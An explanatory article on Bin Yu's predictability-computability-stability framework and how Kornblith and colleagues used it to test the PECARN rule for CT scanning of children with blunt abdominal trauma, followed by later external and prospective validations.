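# Bin Yu's group and the stability testing of clinical decision instruments

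## Clinical decision instruments and the case for testing their stability

A clinical decision instrument, also called a clinical decision rule, is a short, explicit rule that turns a few findings about a patient into a risk group or a recommendation. Emergency departments often use them to decide who needs a scan. Bin Yu, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, works on these rules with the emergency physician Aaron Kornblith, the machine-learning researcher Chandan Singh and others. The group argues that the makers of a rule should check whether it holds up under reasonable changes to the data and the modelling before anyone pays for a large patient study of it. Their main test case is a rule for children with a blunt injury to the trunk, such as from a car crash or a fall.

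The usual test for these children is computed tomography (CT), which builds a cross-sectional picture from X-rays. CT is very good at finding abdominal injuries, but it exposes the child to ionizing radiation. Ugalde, Chaudhari and colleagues (2022), in their protocol *Validation of Prediction Rules for Computed Tomography Use in Children*, report that US emergency departments assess more than 600,000 children a year for abdominal injury. About a quarter of them get an abdominal scan, and 90% of those scanned have no such injury. The highest estimate they cite for the harm from radiation is one solid cancer, over a lifetime, per 485 abdominal scans.

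### The PECARN abdominal rule

The Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network (PECARN) is a group of US emergency departments that pool their patients for research. PECARN's *Abdominal Decision Rule Project* (2008), a study protocol, aimed to reduce both missed injuries and needless scans. Holmes, Lillis and colleagues (2013) reported the result in *Identifying children at very low risk of clinically important blunt abdominal injuries*, which enrolled 12,044 children at 20 emergency departments. Of these, 761 had an abdominal injury, but only 203 had an injury needing intervention, meaning surgery, embolization (blocking a bleeding vessel from the inside), a transfusion, or at least two nights of intravenous fluids. The rule is meant to detect only injuries that need intervention, not those that heal under observation.

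To build the rule, Holmes and colleagues used binary recursive partitioning. The procedure searches for the finding that best separates injured children from the rest, splits the group on it, and repeats the search on what remains. The team considered only findings from the history and the physical examination, and only those on which different examiners tended to agree. Seven made it into the rule, here in descending order of importance:

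- a visible injury to the abdominal wall, such as a seat-belt mark
- a score below 14 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness
- tenderness of the abdomen
- a visible injury to the chest wall
- a complaint of abdominal pain
- decreased breath sounds
- vomiting

The rule classifies a child as very low risk only when all seven findings are absent. A child with even one of them does not necessarily need a scan. According to UMEM Educational Pearls, a teaching series for emergency physicians, such a child is then evaluated under the local trauma protocol, often a stepwise work-up with laboratory tests and further examination.

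The derivation data fit in a small table.

| | Injury needing intervention | No such injury | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule flags the child | 197 | 6,813 | 7,010 |
| Rule clears the child | 6 | 5,028 | 5,034 |
| Total | 203 | 11,841 | 12,044 |

The rule flagged 197 of the 203 patients with the injury, a sensitivity of 97% (95% confidence interval 94% to 99%). It cleared 5,028 of the 11,841 patients without the injury, a specificity of 42.5%. Of the 5,034 patients it cleared, 5,028 did not have the injury, a negative predictive value of 99.9%. Negative predictive value tends to be high when a condition is rare, even if the rule is poor. Clearing all 12,044 children without examining them would give a negative predictive value of 98.3% and a sensitivity of zero.

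The rule flags about 36 children for every injury it catches. Its developers accepted this because missing an injury is much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. A missed injury can leave a child bleeding internally at home, while an extra scan slightly raises the risk of cancer over the following decades. Even if a missed injury counted as no worse than a later cancer, on the highest estimate of the radiation risk the rule would have to spare 485 children a scan to make up for one miss. Many scans could still have been avoided, since 23% of the abdominal scans in the study went to children at very low risk by the rule, according to Physician's Weekly.

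### Yu's framework

In *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance for children*, Kornblith, Singh and colleagues (2022) tested the PECARN rule using a general framework for data analysis from Yu, the senior statistician. According to UCSF's *Aaron Kornblith, MD, MS*, Kornblith treats and studies injured children at the University of California, San Francisco, where he holds a chair in emergency medicine and leads the local PECARN site. He brings the clinical problem and a sense of which analytic choices a doctor would find plausible. Singh wrote a 2022 Berkeley thesis on useful interpretability in machine learning, listed in the bibliography dblp, and with Yu and others produced the software that fitted the alternative rules. James Holmes and Nathan Kuppermann, who were first and last author on the 2013 paper that derived the rule, also helped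 test it as co-authors in 2022.

The framework is called PCS, for predictability, computability and stability. Yu and Kumbier (2019) present it in *Veridical Data Science* as a check on a whole analysis, from framing the question to reporting the result.

Predictability serves as a reality check on a model, which must predict outcomes for patients whose records were not used to build it. If it fails, the analyst revises or discards it. Sensitivity and specificity are the natural measures of how well a clinical instrument predicts.

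Computability is about whether the analysis can be run with the machines and time available. The rest depends on it, because a stability check means running much the same analysis many times.

Most of the novelty lies in stability. Every analyst makes judgment calls, choices that another competent analyst could reasonably make differently. A perturbation is a deliberate, reasonable change to the data, the cleaning or the model, made to see whether the result changes. For example, the coma score runs from 3 to 15, and the PECARN rule reduces it to a yes-or-no question with a cutoff at 14. Another analyst might have chosen a lower cutoff or given the algorithm the whole score as a number. To perturb this judgment call, the analyst refits the rule under each alternative and compares the results. Kornblith and colleagues did this and found that the choice made little difference.

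Yu and Kumbier put the general procedure in symbols. Write D for one version of the data, λ for one way of modelling it, and T(D, λ) for the result of interest, such as the list of findings that end up in the rule. The analyst first settles which versions of the data and which models count as reasonable, and calls the set of models Λ. Next comes a screen on prediction error ℓ, with a threshold τ:

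Λ* = {λ in Λ : ℓ(λ) < τ}

The analyst computes T(D, λ) only for the models in Λ*, on every version of the data, and reports the spread. The spread could be the 10th and 90th percentiles for a number, or the share of runs in which each finding appears for a list of findings. A patient finding that stays important across the models is a stable variable. The ordinary bootstrap confidence interval is a special case that reflects only the chance involved in which patients were sampled.

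### Why test before validating

The case for testing the stability of clinical instruments begins with the number of choices that go into building one. In rebuilding the PECARN rule, Kornblith and colleagues followed the original in dropping any variable missing for more than 5% of children. They also kept the original requirement for agreement between examiners, a lower confidence limit of at least 0.4 on kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Both thresholds are judgment calls, and with a cut-off of 10% for missing data or 0.5 for kappa, a different set of findings might have reached the algorithm. In *Veridical Data Science and PCS Uncertainty Quantification*, Yu describes such calls as a source of hidden uncertainty well beyond the variation from sample to sample. Rewolinski and Yu (2025) offer some evidence for this in *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*,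 where students' choices in cleaning one head-injury dataset changed a rule's error rate about as much as resampling the patients did.

Many prediction tools do worse on new patients. In *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022) ran 158 external validations of 104 heart-disease models, testing the finished models on patients from other places or times. Median discrimination, the probability that a model ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who does not, fell from 0.76 to 0.64. Chance alone gives 0.5, so the median lost nearly half of its margin over chance. These models are risk scores, not bedside rules, but rules fail too. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, a literature review, describes a rule for serious bacterial infection in feverish children that performed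 too poorly on new patients to be useful for care.

Prospective validation, which tests a rule on newly enrolled patients, is slow. Ugalde and colleagues designed such a study for the PECARN abdominal rule and two PECARN rules for head injury. It had to be large enough to show that the abdominal rule rarely missed injuries, with a sensitivity of at least 95% and a negative predictive value whose lower confidence limit was above 99.5%. They calculated that this required at least 55 children with an injury needing intervention and 2,360 whom the rule cleared. Because fewer than 2% of children have such an injury, finding 55 meant enrolling thousands. The study was funded in 2016, and six hospitals enrolled children from December 2016 to September 2021, with a pause for the pandemic. More than 7,500 children joined the abdominal part, and by the end of enrolment the rule was eight years old.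 Many models never reach prospective validation. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a review of 75 studies of sepsis models, found external validation in 27 and prospective evidence in three.

Instability, on the other hand, is easy to detect because the test needs no new patients. The best demonstration comes from outside Yu's group. In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) built a model of 30-day death after a heart attack from 40,830 patients. They then drew 500 bootstrap samples, each made by picking patients at random from the same dataset with replacement, and rebuilt the model in every one. The predictions barely changed. They repeated this with a random 500 of the patients, of whom 35 had died. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% under the original small-sample model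 now got anything from about 0 to 80%, depending on the bootstrap sample. Yet the small model's discrimination, the usual accuracy figure, was 0.82, slightly better than the large model's 0.80, so anyone looking only at that figure would have thought the small model promising.

Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, recommend that developers always check their models' stability. Their checks are narrower than Yu's because they vary only the sample, while PCS also varies the modelling strategy. Both groups agree that a developer can learn a good deal about a model's weaknesses before it is tried in a clinic.

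The conclusion is that researchers should test instruments for stability first and spend validation money on those that pass. Kornblith and colleagues say they would have advised against further validation of the PECARN rule if the rule or its variables had proved unstable. This conclusion depends on instability causing a fair share of the failures, and the evidence for that is mixed. *A matched-pair cluster design study protocol to evaluate implementation*, written for a trial of a Canadian neck-injury rule, lists over-fitting and instability among the reasons rules fail in new populations, but also lists differences in how common the disease is. Gulati and colleagues traced about half of the lost discrimination to a narrower mix of patients in the new data, which refitting on the old data could not have revealed. Because a stable instrument can still fail for reasons like these, passing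 a stability test is a weaker reason to go ahead with validation than failing one is to stop.

The group acknowledges this limit. Its 2022 paper places stability testing between building an instrument and validating it externally, and states that "PCS is not able to replace external validation." The group wanted the PECARN rule validated prospectively before doctors used it.

### Rules a clinician can read

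Kornblith and colleagues considered only instruments that take the form of if-then rules with fewer than ten logical steps. One reason is that doctors have to apply the rules in real time. Another is that clinicians who can see each step can object to one that makes no medical sense, or notice one that will treat some group of patients unfairly. A black-box model, whose inner workings its users cannot follow, may fail in a new hospital for reasons nobody can identify. Kornblith and colleagues add that even a decision tree or a logistic regression becomes unreadable once it is large enough.

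Choosing a readable model may reduce accuracy. The 2022 paper acknowledges that less readable models might have diagnosed better, but doesn't estimate by how much. Rewolinski and Yu accept the same trade-off for head injuries, where a doctor has to understand why a child is going home without a scan and explain it to the family. Relying on one rule fits a little awkwardly with the rest of PCS, which generally favours keeping several good models and combining their predictions, on the principle that several good doctors are better than one. Doctors at the bedside can use only one short rule, so the other models can serve only to test it.

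### Objections in principle

A result can be stable and wrong. The rule that clears every child gives the same answer however the data or the algorithm change, but it misses all 203 injuries. The screen on prediction error is meant to remove such rules. The 2022 study excluded any instrument with a sensitivity below 90% before comparing variables, so it would have excluded the rule that clears every child.

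Screening models by internal validation can catch those that fit badly, but it can't catch unrepresentative data. Internal validation tests a rule on held-out patients from the dataset it was built on, and those patients share that dataset's peculiarities. If its hospitals saw an unusual mix of accidents, or recorded tenderness in their own way, every model may agree and predict the held-out patients well but fail elsewhere, which only external validation would reveal. Riley and colleagues qualify their claim about their heart-attack model accordingly, calling it stable in the population that the development data represent.

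The other objection is that a team that picks gentle perturbations will find its own rule stable, because what counts as "reasonable" is a judgment call. Yu and Kumbier agree that it is. They reply that conventional statistics has the same problem, since a confidence interval rests on a probability model that somebody also had to choose, often with little justification. They also ask the analyst to write down each perturbation and the reasons for it, so that others can dispute the choice. For clinical instruments, Kornblith and colleagues count a choice as reasonable when clinicians and data scientists have worked it out together.

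That is a fair reply to the charge of arbitrariness, though it relies on readers to do much of the checking. The 2022 paper reports that the coding of the coma score and "many other judgment calls" had minimal effect, but it leaves out the results and refers readers to its public code, so sceptics can check the claim with some work. Disclosure also cannot determine how much change is too much, which Yu and Kumbier leave to each field. They asked for trials of the framework well beyond their own case studies, especially by other researchers.

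### From bedside rules to medical foundation models

Alaa and Yu (2024), in *Veridical Data Science for Medical Foundation Models*, extend the argument to foundation models, which are large models, such as the language models behind chatbots, that a developer trains on huge amounts of general data and others then adapt to particular tasks. Unlike a clinical instrument, which starts from one question about one kind of patient, a foundation model starts from no particular question, and two groups make the judgment calls. The developer chooses the training data and methods. The hospital, which usually sees none of that, chooses the task and the wording of the prompts, and the developer may update the model while the hospital is using it.

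Most of the demands fall on developers. Alaa and Yu want them to:

- publish basic disclosures, of the kind the US drug regulator requires, on data, algorithms, prompt design and criteria for release
- record their judgment calls, vary them as far as computing budgets allow, and tell users how performance changed
- stress-test models for high-stakes medical uses on a growing collection of difficult cases
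- invite academics and members of the public to attack a new model before release, and keep monitoring it afterwards

The recommendations for hospitals and other users are fewer. They should examine and report how much the output varies with the wording of a prompt.

The paper is a brief statement of principles and reports no experiment. The original argument assumes an inexpensive early check, which is harder to provide for foundation models. Refitting a seven-finding rule takes minutes on a laptop, but retraining a foundation model with one choice changed can be prohibitively expensive for a hospital. The people who will rely on the result therefore depend on the developer to run the check and publish the findings. Alaa and Yu suggest that the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme of the US National Science Foundation, may help to narrow the gap in computing power. They also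 call for more efficient algorithms and hardware, and for more computing capacity that complies with US patient privacy rules.

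## The 2022 reanalysis of a rule for abdominal injury in children

In the fullest test of its own advice, the group reanalyzed the PECARN abdominal rule and published the results in PLOS Digital Health in August 2022. Kornblith and colleagues wanted to demonstrate PCS on a real clinical instrument and find out whether the rule would still work in other hospitals. They first compared it with rival rules on the PECARN data, then tested all of them on data from children in a different research network.

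### Building the rivals

The 2013 team built its rule from data on all 12,044 children. To guard against overfitting, PECARN's protocol used ten-fold cross-validation, in which software builds a tree on nine-tenths of the children, tests it on the rest, and repeats this until every tenth has served as the test. The average result helps determine the choice of the final tree, which is then built from all the children's data. Kornblith and colleagues instead split the children once, into a development set of 7,985, with 133 injuries needing intervention, and a held-out set of 4,059, with 70.

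Before fitting any model, the analysts replaced each missing value with the median for that finding. For a yes-or-no finding that most children lack, the median is "no", so a blank on the form counted as "no". They also merged findings that largely overlapped.

The team then rebuilt the PECARN rule by the original method and got the same seven findings in the same order. The rivals each stood for a different judgment call about how to turn patient records into a rule. Five of them reached the main comparison:

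- a CART decision tree (classification and regression trees, the method behind the original rule), which splits the children on one finding and can then split both branches again
- a CART rule list, which uses the same search but continues down only one branch, so that it reads as a series of questions
- a Bayesian rule list, which weighs how well an ordered list of if-then statements fits the data against a preference for short lists
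- RuleFit, which gives each of several simple rules a weight and adds up the weights of those that apply to the child
- an iterative random forest, which combines many trees and refits them with more attention to the findings that mattered in the previous round

Logistic regression and a method for finding optimal trees performed poorly, and the team dropped them. Another method, fast interpretable greedy-tree sums, learned exactly the same rules as CART. The competing models are therefore less varied than the list suggests. The PECARN rule, the CART tree and the CART rule list all come from one kind of search, so some of their agreement comes from the shared algorithm. The forest is also an odd inclusion, since the authors elsewhere in the paper give random forests as an example of models too complex to interpret.

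When ranking the instruments, the team weighted sensitivity five times as heavily as specificity. The injuries are so rare that, in the full PECARN data, this weighting makes one missed injury count as much as some 290 children flagged needlessly. One missed injury lowers sensitivity by about half a percentage point, which offsets about 2.5 points of specificity. The ranking was informal, based on the team's reading of curves that plot sensitivity against specificity as the cut-off for flagging a child changes.

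### Results on the held-out children

The table gives the results at the cut-offs that the authors report. The numbers of missed injuries follow from the percentages.

| Instrument | Sensitivity, development | Sensitivity, held-out | Missed, of 70 held-out injuries | Specificity, development | Specificity, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PECARN rule | 98% | 94% | 4 | 43% | 41% |
| RuleFit | 95% | 97% | 2 | 47% | 33% |
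| CART rule list | 94% | 91% | 6 | 29% | 28% |
| Bayesian rule list | 89% | 90% | 7 | 59% | 58% |
| CART decision tree | 95% | 84% | 11 | 58% | 56% |
| Iterative random forest | 98% | 71% | 20 | 70% | 68% |

The forest clearly overfit. It seemed to be the best instrument on the children it was trained on, with the highest specificity and a sensitivity equal to the PECARN rule's, but it missed 20 of the 70 injuries among new children. The CART tree also overfit, though less severely.

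The PECARN rule's fall from 98% to 94% means much less. The rule missed six injuries in all, two in the development set and four in the held-out set. Chance alone would put four or more of those six in the held-out set about one time in nine.

The PECARN rule's 94% is also not a true held-out result, because Holmes and colleagues chose its seven findings using all the PECARN children, including the 4,059 whom the reanalysis later set aside. This gave the rule an advantage over its rivals, which were developed without those children. Rebuilding the rule from the development set alone would have made the comparison fair, but Kornblith and colleagues describe their rebuilding only as a replication on the PECARN dataset.

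RuleFit's sensitivity rose from 95% to 97% on the held-out set, but its specificity fell by 14 points, while no other instrument's moved by more than two. The held-out set included almost 4,000 children without the injury, so chance can't explain a drop that large. Most likely, the analysts took RuleFit's figures at a lower cut-off on the held-out set, which flags more children and so catches more injuries. If so, the 97% doesn't show that a fixed rule kept its sensitivity.

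The team's 90% cut-off for sensitivity removes the forest and the CART tree when applied to the held-out children. On the development set, it would remove the Bayesian rule list, which has a sensitivity of 89% there, and keep the overfitted forest. The team doesn't specify which set they used, though only the held-out set makes sense for screening.

### Three stable findings

To learn which findings the instruments relied on, the team counted how often each one appeared and measured its permutation importance. To measure this, the analyst shuffles the values of one finding, say abdominal tenderness, among the children, leaving the rest of each record unchanged, and runs the model again. The increase in errors shows how much the model relied on tenderness. The measure can understate the importance of findings that tend to occur together, because the model can still use one when the analyst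 shuffles the other.

Three findings were stable by both measures: injury to the abdominal wall, a Glasgow Coma Scale score below 14, and abdominal tenderness. Holmes and colleagues also ranked these three as the most important in 2013. The reanalysis adds evidence that the top of their ranking doesn't depend much on the method used to produce it.

The appendix to the preprint by Kornblith and colleagues reports that RuleFit kept only four terms: the three stable findings and, with a tiny weight, a car crash as the cause of injury. The forest instead ranked chest-wall injury, low blood pressure and vomiting above abdominal tenderness, and two of those three are among the PECARN findings that did not count as stable. The forest predicted badly, which is a good reason to disregard its ranking, but the difference shows that the list of stable variables depends on which models pass the screen.

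The cut-offs vary more between models than the choice of findings does. RuleFit and the forest both separate children with a perfect coma score of 15 from those with lower scores, while the PECARN rule groups scores of 14 and 15 together. A child who scores 14 is therefore normal on this item under the PECARN rule but abnormal under the other two.

The authors left much else untested. They state in their methods that they did not apply PCS to data cleaning, although in the discussion they describe checks on some preprocessing choices, including the coding of the coma score. They refitted the models and found that randomness in the fitting did not matter. But the main results come from a single split of the data. With only 70 held-out injuries, a different split could easily have changed the order of instruments separated by two or three missed injuries.

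### The test on children from other hospitals

The outside data came from the Pediatric Surgical Research Collaborative (PedSRC). Streck, Vogel and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying Children at Very Low Risk for Blunt Intra-Abdominal Injury*, enrolled 2,188 children under 16 at 14 major trauma centres over one year. These children were younger on average than PECARN's and more often hurt in car crashes (46% against 32%). They were also more seriously injured, and 62 (2.8%) had an injury needing intervention, compared with 1.7% in PECARN.

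Kornblith and colleagues had to match the two sets of records finding by finding, and the lead investigators of both studies checked the matches. Vomiting and injury to the abdominal wall corresponded directly. Tenderness, pain and the coma score needed some conversion. The team left out the child's sex because PedSRC had not recorded it.

The PECARN rule caught 60 of the 62 injuries, a sensitivity of 96.8%, with a specificity of 44%. Both children it missed had broken bones and serious abdominal injuries, but none of the rule's seven findings. One, aged five or under, had been in a rollover crash and had a skull fracture, a broken thigh bone and tears in the liver and spleen. The other, aged between six and ten, had fallen more than ten feet and had a severe liver tear. Pain from a fracture can distract a child from pain in the abdomen, which may be why clinicians found nothing there, though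 two cases are too few to establish that.

The three stable findings caught the same 60 children, and the other four (chest-wall injury, abdominal pain, decreased breath sounds and vomiting) added no cases. In the PECARN data, however, the three findings caught 186 injuries and the full rule caught 197. Dropping the other four would have meant missing 11 more children and lowering the sensitivity from 97% to 92%, which the authors call unacceptably low.

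In the March 2022 preprint, the authors concluded from the equal results in PedSRC that both the seven-finding and the three-finding rule would generalize well. In the published version, they made that claim only for the original seven-finding rule and recommended validating it prospectively. The change was sensible, because the three-finding rule had already failed on the larger dataset.

The paper gives a specificity of 44% for both versions of the rule, which is probably wrong for the shorter one. Dropping findings can only shrink the group that a rule flags, so specificity must rise unless every child flagged needlessly had at least one of the three stable findings. That is hard to believe among more than 2,100 children without an injury needing intervention, some of whom will only have vomited or complained of pain. The authors also report that the four extra findings lower specificity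 substantially. The 44% is most likely the full rule's figure. If so, the shorter rule would have spared more children a work-up than the paper suggests.

### What 62 injuries can settle

A sensitivity of 60 out of 62 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 89% to 99.6%. The PedSRC result is therefore compatible with a rule that misses anywhere from one injury in 250 to one in nine. It is encouraging but can't by itself establish that the rule is safe.

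The finding that three variables do the work of seven needs a separate calculation. In PECARN, 11 of 203 injuries, or 5.4%, came to light only through the other four findings. At that rate, about 3.4 of the 62 PedSRC injuries should have depended on them, and the probability of seeing none is

(1 − 11/203)^62 ≈ 0.03

So a result of zero would be surprising if the two groups of children were alike. However, the 11 is itself a small number, and an exact test that allows for chance in both datasets raises the probability to about 5%. Zero cases out of 62 is also consistent with a true share of up to 5.8%, a range that includes the PECARN figure.

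The groups may really differ. PedSRC's children came from major trauma centres and had more severe injuries, which may show up more often as a tender or bruised abdomen. Or the four findings may matter as much in PedSRC as elsewhere, and 62 cases may have been too few to show it. The data can't separate these explanations, and a doctor who dropped the four findings because of PedSRC would be assuming the first.

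How much a finding adds also depends on what else is in the rule. Streck and colleagues built their own rule from the same PedSRC children, using blood tests and a chest X-ray as well as the examination, and it included a complaint of abdominal pain. Their rule was meant to exclude any abdominal injury as well as those needing intervention, so pain can be useful in these children even though it added nothing to the PECARN rule.

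The authors also cite a Brier score of 0.026 as evidence that the rule estimated risk accurately in PedSRC. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1, so lower is better. But when only 2.8% of children have the injury, assigning every child a 2.8% risk yields a score of 0.0275, which is almost as good. The paper's diagram of the rule suggests the estimates were inaccurate, since risks in the PedSRC groups were consistently higher than in the matching PECARN groups.

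### Independence and missed injuries

The PedSRC data are independent in the sense that different hospitals collected them for a different study. The reanalysis team was less independent, because it included Holmes and Kuppermann, who led the original PECARN study, and Christian Streck, who led the PedSRC study. Their knowledge of how each team had recorded its findings was valuable for matching the records, but their involvement also meant that people with a stake in the PECARN rule helped make judgment calls in testing it. The code is public, but access to the PedSRC data is restricted, so an outsider can't easily redo the external test.

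PedSRC may also have missed some injuries. Streck and colleagues report that the share of children scanned ranged from 4% to 96% across its centres. PedSRC did not enrol every consecutive patient, and it followed children up only through medical records, whereas PECARN's protocol called for telephoning the families of children sent home. A child who went home without a scan and later had surgery at another hospital could count as uninjured in PedSRC. If the rule had cleared that child, its sensitivity would look higher than it was. Kornblith and colleagues acknowledge this bias and cite it as one reason for a prospective study.

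Ugalde and colleagues, again including Holmes and Kuppermann, had finished enrolling children in that study six months before the preprint appeared. The reanalysis therefore could not have influenced the decision to pay for validation, but it shows how such a decision might be made. HealthDay's *PECARN Prediction Rules for CT Imaging Show High Accuracy* (2024) reports that the rule later passed, with a sensitivity of 100% in the prospective study.

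### Did the early test predict the later one?

Kornblith and colleagues report that the instruments ranked in the same order in PedSRC as they had under PCS, and conclude that the framework gave useful information before anyone looked at outside data. The next table shows whether the rankings match at the reported cut-offs, with each instrument scored as five times its sensitivity plus its specificity.

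| Instrument | Sensitivity, PedSRC | Missed, of 62 injuries | Specificity, PedSRC | Rank, held-out set | Rank, PedSRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleFit | 97% | 2 | 55% | 1 | 1 |
| PECARN rule | 96.8% | 2 | 44% | 2 | 3 (tie) |
| Bayesian rule list | 95% | 3 | 60% | 3 | 2 |
| CART rule list | 90% | 6 | 39% | 4 | 5 |
| CART decision tree | 94% | 4 | 60% | 5 | 3 (tie) |
| Iterative random forest | 81% | 12 | 63% | 6 | 6 |

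The best and worst instruments kept their ranks, but the order in between changed. The authors ranked whole curves, so their order can differ from this one, but a match that depends on how one reads the curves is weaker evidence than an exact match. The CART tree failed the 90% screen on the held-out children but then did about as well as the PECARN rule in PedSRC. It missed two more injuries and cleared many more children. Its 94% was still below the 95% minimum the team had set for this comparison, so rejecting it was defensible.

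The paper's text is unreliable on this point. It lists the CART tree among the instruments with large declines in PedSRC, but the tree's sensitivity and specificity there (94% and 60%) were almost the same as in development (95% and 58%). One passage describes the CART rule list as steady between development and held-out data, and another describes it as declining. A table caption also gives the split of the PECARN data as 80:20 when it was 66:34, but that error is harmless. The contradictory descriptions matter more because the claim about rankings depends on which instruments count as stable.

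The forest is the clearest success, since the early test exposed a weakness that later appeared in PedSRC. But any test on held-out patients would have caught it, and such tests were standard long before PCS. The prediction specific to stability analysis was that the three stable findings would account for most of the rule's performance in new hospitals. They did, though anyone could have guessed this from the 2013 order of importance.

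Six instruments and one outside dataset are too few to establish that the method can distinguish good rules from bad ones. Five of the six instruments were built for the exercise, and the only published rule passed every test. To find out whether the method saves money, an analyst would have to apply it to a set of published rules, some of which later failed, without knowing which ones had failed.

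## Later patient studies and a survey of published instruments

Two years after Kornblith and colleagues called for a prospective validation of the full PECARN rule, Holmes, Yen and colleagues published one in *PECARN prediction rules for CT imaging of children* (2024). They tested the rule on 7,542 children and adolescents at six emergency departments, four in California and two in Texas. The rule flagged all 145 patients who had an injury needing intervention, a sensitivity of 100% (95% confidence interval 98% to 100%), and cleared 3,488 patients without one. The investigators had planned the sample size to produce a narrow interval like this one.

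The study tested the original seven-finding rule, not the version with only the three stable findings. It therefore supports the group's recommendation but doesn't show whether the other four findings are needed.

The rule cleared 3,488 of the 7,397 children without an injury needing intervention, a specificity of 47%. NICHD's *Prediction strategies may reduce inappropriate CT scans for children and youth*, a summary from the US institute that funded the study, could mislead readers by reporting that the rule correctly identified 100% of the 3,488 patients without serious injury. That sounds like a specificity of 100%, but the 3,488 are only the children the rule cleared, and it flagged another 3,909 who didn't have such an injury.

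The perfect score may be partly due to luck, but if the true sensitivity were 97%, as in the 2013 data, the rule would have about a 1% chance of catching all 145 injuries. The rule caught 60 of 62 injuries in PedSRC, which brings its total across these two outside groups to 205 of 207, or 99%.

Ma's (2025) journal-club summary, *PECARN prediction rules for CT imaging of children*, which shares the study's title, gives more detail on how the investigators checked the results. Doctors scanned 2,440 of the children (32%), and the team followed up after seven days with those sent home. When the team compared examiners' findings in 444 children, the examiners agreed on the rule 85% of the time (kappa 0.69). So the rule's result depended on the examiner for roughly one child in seven. Refitting a model to a single recorded examination can't reveal this variation.

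The study also doesn't show whether the rule reduces scanning, because doctors ordered scans at their own discretion and there was no comparison group. Scanning all 4,054 children the rule flagged would have meant 66% more scans than the doctors ordered. In *PECARN Head and Abdomen Rules…Validated!*, Lesnick (2024) welcomes the rule and plans to use it, but two editors add reservations. Clay Smith warns against scanning every child the rule flags, and Nick Zelt finds the rules safe but isn't convinced that they reduce unnecessary scans. Holmes is more confident, and in UC Davis Health's *New study validates prediction rules for pediatric intra-abdominal and traumatic brain injuries* (2024) he calls for the rules to be "widely disseminated and implemented into clinical practice."

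### An indirect test of the three stable findings

Arnold, Ishimine and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on the shorter rule in *Performance of individual criteria of the Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network*, a secondary analysis of the same 7,542 children. They looked at the 2,986 children who had only one or two of the seven findings. Children with exactly one finding are the most informative, because the rule would clear them if that finding were removed.

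| Only finding present | Children | Injuries needing intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Coma score below 14 | 291 | 16 |
| Injury to the abdominal wall | 321 | 3 |
| Any one of the other five | 1,027 | 2 |
| Total | 1,639 | 21 |

Two of the three stable findings account for 19 of the 21 injuries. The SGEM (2025), a teaching series for emergency physicians, reports no injuries needing intervention among children whose only finding was abdominal pain, vomiting, abnormal breath sounds or abdominal tenderness. By elimination, the other two injuries were in children whose only finding was a chest-wall injury.

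Chest-wall injury isn't one of the three stable findings, so a rule with only those three would have missed at least two of the 145 injuries, for a sensitivity of at most 98.6%. The other four findings added cases here, though they had added none in PedSRC.

Counting only children with a single finding understates the value of any finding that usually comes with another. A child with a tender abdomen will often complain of pain too, and then counts as having two findings. The zero for tenderness therefore may not contradict the stability analysis, which ranked tenderness among the top three. The same method of counting favors a low coma score. A barely conscious child can't report pain and may not react when a doctor presses on the abdomen, so the low score may be the only finding.

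Data on the children with two findings could therefore settle the matter. These 1,347 children had 27 injuries needing intervention. Ten of those injuries were in children with a low coma score, whom the shorter rule would also flag. The shorter rule might catch or miss the other 17, because it would flag a child with tenderness and pain but miss one with pain and vomiting. In their headline figures, Arnold and colleagues single out three injuries in children with decreased breath sounds and one other finding, but that other finding may or may not be a stable one.

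Among children with one or two findings, the shorter rule would have missed between 2 and 19 injuries. Missing 19 would lower its sensitivity to 87%, well below what the 2022 team considered acceptable. If the four extra findings accounted for the same share of injuries as in the 2013 data, they would account for about eight of the 145, which is within that range. A few children with three or four findings might also have had none of the three stable ones. The investigators could use their existing records to count how many of the 145 had none of the three.

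Doctors have drawn more practical conclusions from the same figures. *Evaluating the PECARN Abdominal Trauma Rule in the grey zone*, from St Emlyn's, suggests that children with only vomiting, pain or tenderness can probably be observed instead of scanned, but it recommends external validation before anyone subdivides the rule on this basis. That caution seems right, since some pairs of findings occurred in very few children.

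### The same PedSRC children, judged by another outcome

In *Multicenter external validation of the Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network rule* (2025), the trauma surgeons Frederick, Vogel and colleagues reported their own test of the PECARN rule on the 2,188 PedSRC children. The rule again caught 60 of the 62 injuries needing intervention. This confirms the 2022 calculation but isn't new evidence about the rule, because the patients were the same. Christian Streck co-wrote both papers.

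The specificity rose from 44% in 2022 to 46.6%, a difference of about 55 children whom one team's version of the rule flagged and the other's cleared. The most likely reason is that the teams translated PedSRC's records into PECARN's seven findings slightly differently, or treated missing entries differently. If so, this is an unplanned example of what Yu's group means by a judgment call, and it is reassuring that the sensitivity didn't change.

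Changing the outcome had a much larger effect. Frederick and colleagues also counted every abdominal injury, including those that needed no intervention. The rule identified 227 of 261, or 87%. (The abstract gives 86.6% and mentions 35 missed injuries, which would mean the rule identified 226.) Of the missed injuries, 22 were liver lacerations. Among the roughly 990 children the rule cleared, about one in 28 had some abdominal injury, and about one in 500 had an injury that needed intervention.

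The two research teams reached different verdicts, each of which follows from the outcome the team chose. Holmes and colleagues call the rule a safe way to reduce inappropriate scanning. Frederick and colleagues conclude that it misses some clinically important injuries, and they want doctors to add blood tests and a chest X-ray. An emergency physician deciding whether a child might bleed to death needs to know about injuries that require treatment. A surgeon may also want to know about a liver tear that will heal by itself, because the child might need monitoring in hospital. According to Smith's note in Lesnick, the rule also failed to flag 42 solid-organ injuries in the prospective study, but these didn't count as misses because nobody intervened.

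The surgeons' proposed addition has some support, since 34 of the 35 missed children had an abnormal blood test or X-ray. Its downside depends on how many uninjured children would also have an abnormal result. Streck's own 2017 rule already used these tests, so the addition would make the PECARN rule more like it.

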